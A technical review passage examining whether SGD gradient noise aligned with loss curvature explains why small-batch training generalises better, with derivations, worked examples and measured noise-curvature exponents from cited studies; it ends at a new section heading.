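# Does curvature-dependent gradient noise explain why stochastic training generalises well?

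## What does the hypothesis claim?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's many internal values, called weights, in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on a set of examples. SGD computes each step from a small random sample of the examples instead of all of them. Engineers adopted it because it takes less computation, and the randomness seemed like a drawback. Yet networks trained with small samples at each step often do better on new data than networks trained with large ones, which is surprising because a larger sample gives a more accurate step.

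One explanation is that the randomness in training is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. On this account, it drives training away from sharply curved solutions and toward flat ones, which work better on new data. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, say it is widely believed that training escapes toward flatter regions, and they call the match between noise and curvature "the decisive mechanism" behind this escape.

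A large network can usually fit its training data in many different ways. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2018) note in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that many solutions can share the lowest possible training loss and still perform very differently on new data. Something other than the loss must determine which one training reaches, which leaves room for an explanation based on gradient noise.

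### The update and its noise

Write w for the list of all weights and ℓᵢ(w) for the loss on training example i. With N examples, the training loss L(w) is the average of the ℓᵢ(w), and its gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction of steepest increase. At each step SGD draws a random minibatch of B examples and moves the weights against the average gradient of that minibatch:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla \ell_i(w_t)$$

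The learning rate η scales each step, and B is the batch size. Full-batch gradient descent uses all N examples at every step, so it involves no sampling. Gradient noise is the difference between the minibatch gradient and ∇L(w). It averages to zero over all the minibatches SGD could draw, but on any single step it moves the weights to a different point than the full gradient would.

The noise covariance C is the matrix that gives the strength of this noise in each direction of weight space. For minibatches much smaller than the training set,

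$$C \approx \frac{1}{B}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \ell_i \nabla \ell_i^{\top} - \nabla L\, \nabla L^{\top}\right]$$

The bracket measures how much the gradients of individual examples differ from one another, and the factor 1/B comes from averaging over the minibatch. Some papers write this factor separately from C. Noise is isotropic if it has equal strength in every direction and anisotropic otherwise. C also changes with the weights. At a solution that fits every example exactly, a condition called interpolation, each per-example gradient is zero and the noise disappears.

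In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) trace the noise in SGD to the loss itself. Each minibatch has its own loss surface, and the algorithm takes an ordinary downhill step on that surface. A dust grain in water, by contrast, receives random kicks from outside that don't depend on the slope it sits on. It is therefore at least plausible that the noise in SGD is related to curvature.

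### One sharp direction and one flat direction

Take a network with only two weights and the training loss

$$L(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(100\,w_1^2 + w_2^2\right)$$

The lowest point is at (0, 0). Moving 0.1 from there along w₁ raises the loss by 0.5, while moving the same distance along w₂ raises it by only 0.005, so w₁ is the sharp direction and w₂ the flat one. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, here with 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues, written λ, are the curvatures, which measure how fast the slope changes along each direction. From (0.1, 0.1), with η = 0.01 and no noise, one step of gradient descent takes w₁ to 0 but w₂ only to 0.099, so it corrects the error in the sharp direction at once and the error in the flat direction very slowly.

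Real networks have far more directions, and most of them are flat. In the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) report that trained networks usually have a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. Researchers summarise a solution's sharpness in one number, most often the largest eigenvalue or the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues). These two measures can rank solutions differently. In the example, the largest eigenvalue is 100 and the trace is 101. A solution with curvatures of 60 and 50 would be flatter by the largest eigenvalue but sharper by the trace, which is 110.

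With gradient noise, the weights keep jittering around (0, 0) instead of settling there. The term weight fluctuations, written Σ, refers to the covariance of this jitter. It differs from C, the covariance of the noise itself, because how far the weights spread also depends on how strongly the loss pulls them back. Several papers, including that of Zhu and colleagues, use Σ for the noise covariance, so the two are easy to confuse.

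A single bowl has only one minimum, so training can't reach a flatter or sharper one. Suppose instead that the floor is level along w₂, but the walls along w₁ are steeper at some values of w₂ than at others. Every point on the floor then has the same training loss, but some points are flatter than others. A connected set of solutions like this is a valley of minima, and large networks seem to have many of them.

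The last term is the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on the training data and on new data. Some key papers use the same phrase for the difference in test accuracy between small-batch and large-batch training. "Small-batch advantage" is a clearer name for the second difference.

### Where the idea came from

Interest in flatness predates interest in noise. In *Flat Minima* (1997), Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays about the same. They argued that a network at a sharp minimum needs precise weights, which take many bits to write down, whereas a network at a flat minimum still works when its weights are roughly rounded. The principle of minimum description length favours the hypothesis with the shortest description, so the flat network counts as simpler and should overfit less.

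They did not expect noise to lead training to such solutions. Their algorithm added an explicit penalty for weight precision to the training loss. An earlier conference paper, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, reports a test with 200 noisy training points, in which the lowest possible error rate was 9.27%. Over ten runs, ordinary training ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, and the flatness-seeking method ended between 0.00 and 0.25 above it. The experiment was small, and the method also pruned unneeded parts of the network, so flatness was not the only thing that changed.

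Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) brought noise into the discussion with *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. Training accuracy was high with both batch sizes, but test accuracy was higher with small batches on all six networks. They also measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss they could find inside a tiny box around each solution, expressed as a percentage of one plus the loss at that solution.

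| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
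| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Keskar and colleagues proposed that gradient noise pushes the weights out of sharp basins until they reach one flat enough that they stay there, and that large batches produce too little noise to do this. Their data are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others, because changing the batch size changed the noise, the sharpness and the accuracy together. They also trained with Adam, which, unlike plain SGD, rescales the step for each weight.

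The small-batch advantage also turned out to depend on other training settings. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), Hoffer and colleagues attributed it to large-batch training making fewer updates, and removed it by adjusting the number of updates. Goyal and colleagues trained on the ImageNet image dataset with batches of up to 8,192 and lost no accuracy when they raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and warmed it up gradually.

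That proportionality arises because each step adds a random displacement with variance proportional to η²/B, and covering a given distance down a slope takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η. The variance that builds up on the way is therefore proportional to η/B. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) centred their account on this ratio in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*. They trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. Higher η/B went with a lower largest eigenvalue of H and better validation accuracy, and runs with the same ratio behaved similarly.

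The rule has limits. In the peer-reviewed version, *Width of Minima Reached by Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), multiplying both η and B by 11, which keeps their ratio the same, lowered validation accuracy from 83.0% to 81.0% with 12,000 training examples, and from 90.4% to 89.7% with 45,000. More noise is also not always better. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a small network on 1,000 images of digits and found that test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate, as one would expect if the ratio matters.

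η/B fixes the overall size of the noise. It carries no information about direction, and the curvature hypothesis is about direction.

### Four links

In its present form the hypothesis joins four claims:

1. Gradient noise follows curvature: it is strongest in the directions where the loss is sharpest.
2. Noise of this kind moves training to flatter solutions.
3. Flatter solutions generalise better.
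4. This accounts for the advantage of stochastic training.

Authors often move from one claim to the next within a single sentence. For example, *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) presents theory and measurements for a positive correlation between C and H in diffusion models, networks that generate images by removing noise step by step. It then adds that the correlation can bias training toward flatter minima with better generalisation. The correlation is evidence for the first claim, but the claims about flatter minima and generalisation need separate evidence, because one claim can be true while another is false.

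Flatness might help generalisation even if gradient noise did not contribute to it. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed their algorithm to use this third link without the first two. The second link can also fail on its own. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) starts from the view that SGD reduces the fluctuation of its own gradients, and shows that for the squared-error loss this reduces sharpness only when the errors in the training labels are equally strong in every output direction. The third link depends on how one measures flatness, since in many networks rescaling the weights changes the curvature without changing any output.

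Even if the first three links held, the fourth could still fail. The flattening might be too slight to matter, or the advantage of small-batch training might come from something else, such as the number of updates. The fourth link is the claim people usually care about, and it is the hardest to establish because it concerns how much the mechanism contributes rather than whether it exists.

### Two readings of the noise

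Two different pictures go under the name of this hypothesis, and they disagree about what the noise looks like.

The constant-temperature reading, borrowed from physics, treats the weights as a particle in a warm fluid, with isotropic noise of constant strength acting as heat. The particle moves furthest in the directions where the loss pulls it back least, so the variance of the weights along a direction is proportional to 1/λ. In the two-weight example, the variance along w₂ would be 100 times the variance along w₁. Wide basins also hold more probability because they contain more volume at low loss. Jastrzębski and colleagues derive a formula for two minima of equal depth. If one has curvatures of 100 and 1 and the other 100 and 4, the weights are twice as likely to be in the wider one. The derivation assumes isotropic noise, a vanishingly small η/B and an exponentially long run, and they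 say these assumptions are too restrictive for practical training. Smith and Le also assume isotropic noise, though they acknowledge that minibatch noise is not isotropic.

Versions of this reading are still current. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) propose that SGD at a fixed learning rate minimises U − TS, where U is the average training loss, S is the entropy, or spread, of the weights, and T is a temperature that rises with the learning rate. They measure T from the trade-off between loss and spread, so the noise need not be equal in every direction. In networks large enough to fit all their training data, T dropped to zero at small learning rates.

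In the curvature-following reading, the noise itself is stronger where the loss is sharp. It moves the weights more along w₁ than along w₂, which makes it hard for training to stay at a sharp solution. Zhu and colleagues argue that noise of this shape leaves sharp minima faster than isotropic noise of the same total size. Their argument doesn't depend on the basin's volume or on training long enough to reach equilibrium.

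The two are easy to confuse because both favour flat solutions, so finding a flat solution at the end of training doesn't show which one was responsible. Jastrzębski and colleagues use both in one paper, setting C equal to H in one calculation and making C isotropic in the next. *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (Zhang, Saxe and colleagues, 2018) combines a temperature at which wide minima are favoured with a noise structure biased toward them.

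The size of the weight fluctuations in different directions can show how gradient noise depends on curvature. Constant isotropic noise makes the weights vary most in flat directions. Jastrzębski and colleagues calculate that if the noise covariance C equals the Hessian H, the weights vary equally in all directions, because the stronger noise in sharp directions is cancelled by the stronger gradient pulling the weights back. Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, reported that under SGD the weights vary less in flatter directions, the opposite of what constant isotropic noise would produce.

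## Does gradient noise follow the curvature of the loss?

In the networks researchers have measured, gradient noise is usually strongest where the loss is sharpest. Many theoretical papers make the more exact assumption that the noise covariance C is proportional to the Hessian H. If so, C and H would have the same eigenvectors, a direction with twice the curvature would have twice the noise variance, and the ratio of noise to curvature would stay the same as the weights move. The evidence is much stronger for some of these properties than for others.

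Zhang and colleagues use an argument about units to show that a fixed ratio can't hold for every loss. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies every gradient by 10, so H grows by a factor of 10 but C by a factor of 100. The constant that links C to H must therefore have the units of the loss. There are two standard derivations of the link, one for log-likelihood losses and one for squared error, and the constant comes from a different source in each.

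### Log-likelihood losses

A classifier assigns a probability p(y|x) to each label y for an input x. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is ℓ = −log p(y|x) for the correct label y, so it is a negative log-likelihood. The derivation uses the Fisher information matrix F, which is the average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ when the labels are drawn from the model's probabilities instead of the data.

Differentiating ℓ = −log p twice gives

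$$\nabla^2 \ell = \nabla \ell\, \nabla \ell^{\top} - \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p}$$

Averaging both sides over labels drawn from the model turns the last term into the sum of ∇²p over all labels. This sum is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. The average curvature under the model's own labels is therefore exactly F.

Two assumptions turn this into a statement about C and H. The first is a small average gradient: near a minimum ∇L is close to zero, so C is about 1/B times the average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ over the training data. The other is matching probabilities: if the labels in the data follow the same distribution as the model's labels, that average equals F, and so does H. Together they give

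$$C \approx \frac{1}{B} F \approx \frac{1}{B} H$$

The choice of units is not a problem here because a log-likelihood has a fixed scale. Multiplying −log p by 10 would give the negative logarithm of numbers that no longer add up to 1.

Zhu and colleagues used this argument for weights close to the "ground truth" and large amounts of data, and proved versions of it for a network with one hidden layer. They neglect ∇L because the noise is much larger than the average gradient late in training. That seems reasonable at that stage, though not at the start.

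Matching probabilities is a much stronger requirement. Zhang and colleagues point out that each training input has one fixed label, so a model that matches the training set must give every correct label a probability of exactly 1. Softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, reaches 1 only with infinitely large weights, so no network trained in practice satisfies the condition.

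Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.99. With respect to the score from which it computes this probability, the squared gradient is 0.01² = 0.0001, while the curvature is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, which is 99 times as large. The two would agree on average if the label were wrong 1% of the time, because a wrong label has a squared gradient of 0.98. These rare cases supply 99% of the Fisher average, but a training set that the network fits confidently doesn't contain them. If the network is confidently wrong and gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01, the squared gradient is 0.98, much larger than the curvature, which is still 0.0099.

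Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, bound the squared distance between C and H by a constant times the χ² divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data's. They warn that this divergence is poorly correlated with the loss, because a single example with a badly underestimated probability can make it very large.

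More data doesn't necessarily make the noise match the curvature either. Thomas and colleagues give the example of estimating the mean of some data points by minimising the average of ½‖x − θ‖². The Hessian is the identity matrix whatever the data, while the covariance of the per-example gradients is the covariance of the data. If the data spread ten times as widely in one direction as in another, the noise does too, although the curvature is the same in both. A larger sample doesn't fix this because the error is in the model, which assumes the data have equal variance in every direction.

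Statisticians have long treated the gradient covariance and the Hessian H as separate for this reason. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, recover the result that the gradient covariance, Fisher matrix and Hessian are equal at the best weights when the likelihood is correctly specified. For other losses, where neither the gradient covariance nor the Hessian determines the other, they use the classical "sandwich" formula, which places the gradient covariance between two copies of H⁻¹.

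### Squared error

For squared error the derivation doesn't need probabilities. Let f(xᵢ; w) be the network's output for example i, rᵢ = f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ its error, or residual, and gᵢ the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The loss on the example is ℓᵢ = ½rᵢ², and its gradient is rᵢgᵢ. Therefore

$$\nabla \ell_i \nabla \ell_i^{\top} = r_i^2\, g_i g_i^{\top} = 2\ell_i\, g_i g_i^{\top}$$

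If the average gradient is small again, C is 1/B times the average of the right-hand side. The next step replaces the average of a product by the product of two averages:

$$C \approx \frac{1}{B}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} 2\ell_i\, g_i g_i^{\top} \approx \frac{2L}{B}\,G, \qquad G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

This step assumes decoupling, meaning that the size of an example's error is unrelated to the direction or size of its gradient gᵢ. The factor 2L makes the units match.

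To get from G to the Hessian one also needs small residuals, since

$$H = G + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i \nabla^2 f(x_i; w)$$

The second term disappears when the network fits every example, or when f is linear in the weights. It can be large early in training, when H may have negative eigenvalues. A covariance matrix can't have negative eigenvalues, so C can't be proportional to H at such a point. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (Wu, Wang and Su, 2022) makes this objection to earlier work and also says that C ≈ 2L·G/B cannot be true in general.

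Requiring small residuals causes a problem at interpolation, where the noise disappears but H equals G, which is normally not zero. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) uses this fact to reject the common assumption that C is approximately H. Near an interpolating solution, C may still have the shape of H, but it shrinks with the loss, so the ratio between them is not fixed. A theory that sets C equal to a constant times H therefore includes noise at the solution, where SGD has none.

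Noisy labels change this, because then the residuals can't all vanish unless the network memorises the errors. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) analyses linear regression with noisy labels, where the gradient noise depends on the sampled inputs, the label errors and the current weights. With some label noise and typical settings, one can ignore the dependence on the current weights and use the value of C at the solution. Whether that value is proportional to H depends on decoupling.

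### A regression in which decoupling fails

Consider a linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ in which half the inputs are (2, 0) and the other half are (0, 1). The gradient of the output is just the input, so

$$H = G = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The batch size is 1, and the loss is four times as sharp along w₁ as along w₂. The labels contain errors, so the residuals still vary at the minimum, though they average zero within each group. The average gradient there is zero and H equals G exactly, so decoupling is the only assumption in doubt.

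Suppose first that the residuals have a variance of 0.1 in both groups. Then the noise variance is ½ × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2 along w₁ and ½ × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05 along w₂, so C = diag(0.2, 0.05), which is 0.1 times H. This matches the formula, since L is 0.05 and 2L is 0.1.

If the residual variance in the second group rises to 0.4 and the first group is unchanged, the noise along w₂ becomes ½ × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. Then C = diag(0.2, 0.2), so the noise is isotropic even though the loss isn't. The average loss is now 0.125, and C ≈ 2L·G/B would give diag(0.5, 0.125), which overestimates the noise in the sharp direction and underestimates it in the flat one. With a variance above 0.4 in the second group, the noise would be strongest in the flat direction.

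H is the same in all these cases because this model's curvature depends only on the inputs. The noise also depends on how large the errors are and which inputs they occur on. In a real dataset, the errors could be uneven if the labels for one kind of picture were less reliable than the others, and a constant-temperature model would then describe the noise better than a curvature-following one. Thomas and colleagues find the same condition for linear regression with several outputs, where C is proportional to H if the label errors are equally strong and uncorrelated across the outputs. Uneven label errors can also change which solution SGD reaches.

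### Measuring the alignment

Wu and colleagues replaced proportionality with a weaker condition. Their alignment factor is

$$\mu = \frac{B\,\mathrm{Tr}(CG)}{2L\,\|G\|_F^2}$$

where Tr is the trace and ‖G‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of G. If C = 2L·G/B holds exactly, μ is 1. The factor is a product of two numbers, α and β. The cosine similarity α between C and G measures whether the noise is in the sharp directions, and β measures how large the noise is relative to the loss. They designed μ to bound how sharp a solution can be before SGD becomes unstable there.

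Their lower bound relies on the gradients gᵢ. If gᵢᵀGgᵢ is similar in size for every example, it matters little which examples have large errors. When ∇L is negligible, μ is at least the smallest gᵢᵀGgᵢ divided by the average. Wu and colleagues report that per-example losses are never uniform in practice, so the argument has to use uniform gradients instead.

For linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between layers, they proved that μ is at least 1 at every setting of the weights. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and an unlimited supply of fresh examples. For random-feature models, in which only the last layer learns, they proved that μ is at least on the order of 1/d, where d is the number of input dimensions. This bound holds with high probability if the number of examples is at least on the order of d⁵ and there are at least as many features as examples. Neither bound gets weaker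 as the model gets larger.

In trained networks the factor was clearly positive. Wu and colleagues tracked it in a linear network, a random-feature model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and α stayed close to 1 throughout training. When they made the convolutional network more than a hundred times larger, μ fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0. The factor was also well above zero for VGG-19 and ResNet-110, two deep image classifiers, on the full CIFAR-10 dataset.

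With only two weights, the test is hardly informative, because μ can be clearly positive even when the noise ignores curvature. In the regression with isotropic noise, α is 0.86 and μ is 0.47. Even if the first group had no errors and the noise acted only along the flat direction, μ would still be 0.12.

α is more useful when there are many weights. If ten directions out of a million have equal, large curvature and the rest are flat, isotropic noise gives an α of about 0.003. A value close to 1 in a real network therefore shows that the noise is concentrated in the sharp directions.

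But α depends very little on the flat directions, which are most of the directions in a network, because the largest eigenvalues dominate the calculation. For example, if two directions have curvatures of 100 and 1 and noise variances of 100 and 5, α is 0.999, even though the noise in the flat direction is five times too strong for proportionality. With the same curvatures, noise proportional to the square of the curvature would also give an α above 0.999.

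*A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) addresses part of this problem by considering one fixed direction at a time. It shows that the noise along a direction follows the curvature along it in linear models, including those with many more weights than examples. This is a stronger kind of alignment than a positive μ, but the paper establishes it only for linear models.

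Thomas and colleagues compared the Hessian H with the gradient covariance in small networks. They combined five architectures, from logistic regression to small convolutional networks, with three image datasets, three learning rates, two batch sizes and five training-set sizes. Each run lasted 750,000 steps. They shrank the images to 7 × 7 grey pixels so that they could compute the matrices exactly. H did not line up with the gradient covariance early in training, but their cosine similarity quickly became very high.

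The gradient covariance was still larger, with a greater trace than H or F, while H and F were close to each other. Confident mistakes would produce this kind of gap, as in the two-label calculation above. The experiment therefore supports the claim that noise and curvature share their main directions, but it doesn't justify treating C as H/B. Like α, the cosine similarity used here is insensitive to flat directions.

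### A power law between noise and curvature

Zhang and colleagues compared the two matrices direction by direction, which is necessary to find out how the noise changes from sharp to flat directions. They also derived C without assuming a likelihood or decoupling.

They start from the difference between the gradients of two minibatches and pair each example in one with a similar example of the same class in the other. Consider a fully connected layer with weights W and input a. Replacing a by a + Δa changes the layer's output by WΔa. One could get the same change by keeping the input and shifting the weights by

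$$\Delta W = \frac{(W \Delta a)\, a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}$$

Swapping one example for a similar one is therefore equivalent to a small shift in the weights. Let hₚ be the Hessian of the loss on a single example p. The gradient changes by about hₚ times the shift, and averaging the outer products of these changes gives

$$C \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2B}\,\langle h_p^2 \rangle, \qquad H = \langle h_p \rangle$$

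The angle brackets denote an average over examples, and σ² is the variance of the equivalent weight shifts. On this account, C is an average of squared curvatures and H is an average of curvatures, which explains why they are similar but not proportional.

The derivation assumes that paired examples are close and that the per-example gradients are small compared with the curvature multiplied by the size of the weights. It also assumes that the shifts are about equally strong in all directions and nearly uncorrelated between examples. It doesn't require the network to fit every example exactly. Zhang and colleagues checked these approximations numerically and found that they worked well late in training.

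Now let Hᵢᵢ be the curvature along the i-th eigenvector of H and Cᵢᵢ the noise variance along the same direction. If no example has negative curvature and none has a curvature above κ, then

$$H_{ii}^2 \;\le\; \langle h_p^2 \rangle_{ii} \;\le\; \kappa\, H_{ii}$$

The left side holds because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. If the noise follows a power law, Cᵢᵢ ∝ Hᵢᵢ^γ, down to very small curvatures, the exponent γ must be between 1 and 2. An exponent of 1 means the noise variance is proportional to the curvature. With an exponent of 1.5, a direction with 100 times the curvature has 1,000 times the noise variance.

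Zhang and colleagues trained networks with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 on subsets of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They then fitted γ over the few hundred to 1,500 sharpest directions. Each value below is the mean of four runs.

| Data and network | Squared error: 3, 6 and 10 classes | Cross-entropy: 3, 6 and 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.07, 1.01, 0.96 | 1.22, 1.19, 1.14 |
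| MNIST, convolutional | 0.99, 1.03, 0.98 | 1.38, 1.33, 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.12, 1.03, 1.00 | 1.27, 1.43, 1.51 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.04, 1.00, 1.01 | 1.10, 1.08, 1.08 |

With squared error, the noise is nearly proportional to the curvature, as C ≈ 2L·G/B suggests. With cross-entropy, it grows faster than the curvature in every case, although the Fisher argument implies proportionality for this kind of loss. A few squared-error values fall slightly below 1, so the theoretical lower bound is only approximate in practice.

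Zhang and colleagues traced the difference between cross-entropy and squared error to the individual examples. For both losses, one large eigenvalue dominates the curvature of each example. With cross-entropy, the most sharply curved examples also tend to curve along the sharp directions of H, so squaring the curvatures strengthens those directions most. When they replaced the examples' largest eigenvalues with their mean, the cross-entropy exponent fell toward 1, while the squared-error results hardly changed. Why cross-entropy produces this pattern is still unknown.

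The power law applies to one fully connected layer at a time. Each fit covers about 2,500 weights, and in the convolutional networks these belong to a fully connected layer near the output. In a network with four hidden weight matrices, γ fell from about 1.39 in the layer nearest the input to 1.11 in the layer nearest the output. When Zhang and colleagues analysed all the layers together, the points no longer formed a single straight line on logarithmic axes, so no single exponent describes the whole network. The formula with squared curvatures still predicted the noise well.

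Zhang and colleagues also tested whether C and H have the same eigenvectors. Two symmetric matrices share eigenvectors if they commute, meaning CH = HC. The standard test measures the size of CH − HC relative to the sizes of C and H. As a baseline, they rotated C at random while keeping its eigenvalues, which destroys any alignment with H. In some cases, the original C and H were further from commuting on this test than the randomly rotated C and H.

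Their explanation is that CH − HC multiplies each off-diagonal entry of C by the difference between two curvatures, so a small overlap between a very sharp direction and a flat one has a large effect. They therefore divided each off-diagonal entry by the noise strengths of the two directions it connects to get a correlation. For the 100 sharpest directions in the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, the average size of these correlations was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation.

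The explanation is sound, and the second test is good evidence that the eigenvectors align far better than chance. The alignment isn't perfect, but the remaining overlap is mostly in the sharpest directions, which matter most for the hypothesis.

### Diffusion models and language models

Almost all of these measurements come from image classifiers. For diffusion models, *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* derives a link between noise and curvature that doesn't depend on the network's architecture. Let s be the logarithm of how much more probable a particular path from picture to random noise is under the process that adds the noise than under the model's learned reversal of it. The average of s is proportional to the training loss, and s obeys an exact rule from physics called a fluctuation theorem:

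$$\langle e^{-s} \rangle = 1$$

Expanding this rule shows that the average of s equals half its variance plus higher-order terms. Differentiating both sides twice with respect to the weights turns the left side into the Hessian of the loss, up to a constant. The right side contains the covariance of the gradients of s, which is the gradient noise for single paths. It also contains the covariance of s with its own curvature, and higher-order terms.

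The argument is closely related to the Fisher derivation, because the fluctuation theorem also relies on probabilities adding up to 1. It gives a reason to expect a positive relationship between C and H, but doesn't show that they are proportional, since the other terms needn't be small.

The accompanying experiment trained a U-Net, a standard image-generating network, on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs. The full Hessian would have required too much computation, so the researchers used groups of about 1,000 weights from fully connected, convolutional, attention and normalisation layers. Noise increased with curvature in every layer type. The exponent relating the two was about 1 across all the layers together, but smaller within each layer.

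An exponent below 1 means the noise still rises with curvature, but less than proportionally. It is below the range of 1 to 2 that Zhang and colleagues derived for fully connected layers. The overall exponent of 1 may partly reflect differences between layers, since a layer with large gradients is likely to have both strong noise and high curvature. These models were trained with Adam, so they may have reached regions of weight space that plain SGD wouldn't.

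There is less evidence for language models. *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) studied a six-layer LLaMA-style model with 120 million weights, trained on batches of 480 sequences. For each weight matrix in a layer, it compared the main directions of the gradient with the sharpest directions of the Hessian. The gradient, treated as a matrix, has one set of main directions for its rows and another for its columns. One set covered the sharpest Hessian directions well, and the other partly matched them.

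This suggests that gradients and curvature share their main directions in language models too. But the comparison used the full gradient, which includes the average gradient as well as the noise, and it covered only the leading directions. It therefore doesn't show how strong the noise is in the flat directions of a language model, or what exponent, if any, relates noise strength to curvature.

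## Do weights fluctuate more in flat directions or in sharp ones?

In trained networks, the weights seem to vary by about the same amount in all the sharpest directions and by less in the flatter ones. Inverse-curvature scaling would instead make them vary most in the flattest directions. Most measurements show that the variance falls as the loss gets flatter, but there is less agreement about how quickly it falls and why.

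Gradient noise is usually strongest in sharp directions, but so is the loss gradient's pull back toward the minimum. Whether weights fluctuate more in sharp or flat directions depends on which of the two grows faster with curvature.

### The balance between noise and pull

Take a single direction with curvature λ, and let θ be the distance from the lowest point along it. The slope of the loss at θ is λθ. If ξ is the gradient noise in this direction on a given step, the SGD update is

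$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\xi_t$$

Each step multiplies the old distance by 1 − ηλ and adds a random kick. Let c be the variance of ξ, which is the entry of the noise covariance C for this direction. If the kicks are independent of one another and of θ, one step turns a variance of Var into (1 − ηλ)²Var + η²c. The fluctuations are stationary, meaning that their size no longer changes, when the variance is the same before and after the step:

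$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\eta^2 c}{1-(1-\eta\lambda)^2} = \frac{\eta c}{\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)}$$

The formula holds only when ηλ is between 0 and 2. Above 2, each step overshoots the lowest point and lands farther from it than it started, so the variance grows without limit. When ηλ is small, the formula is close to ηc/(2λ).

The table gives the variance for a learning rate of 0.01 in a sharp direction and a flat one, under three assumptions about the noise.

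| Noise variance c | Weight variance at λ = 10 | Weight variance at λ = 0.1 | Where the weights vary more |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 (isotropic) | 0.00053 | 0.050 | Flat direction, by a factor of about 95 |
| c = λ | 0.0053 | 0.0050 | Nearly equal |
| c = λ² | 0.053 | 0.00050 | Sharp direction, by a factor of about 105 |

Weight variance is inversely proportional to curvature only in the first row, so this scaling requires noise that doesn't depend on curvature. If c is proportional to λ^γ, the weight variance is proportional to λ^(γ−1) when ηλ is small. With the exponents of about 1 that Zhang, Yang and Tu measured for squared error, the weights would vary about equally in every direction. With an exponent of 1.5, the top of their range for cross-entropy, a direction with 100 times the curvature would have 10 times the weight variance.

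The formula leaves some things out. Ignashin and colleagues also let the curvature vary from one minibatch to the next, with variance Γ, and this changes the result to

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\eta c}{\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)-\eta\Gamma}$$

Here c is the noise variance at the lowest point. Variation in curvature makes the fluctuations larger, and they stay finite only if ηΓ is smaller than λ(2 − ηλ). It therefore takes much less variation in curvature to make them infinite in a flat direction than in a sharp one.

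When a network interpolates its training data, c is zero, so the gradient noise and the weight fluctuations both vanish. Classifiers trained with cross-entropy always have a small remaining loss, so their weights keep moving.

### The inverse variance–flatness relation

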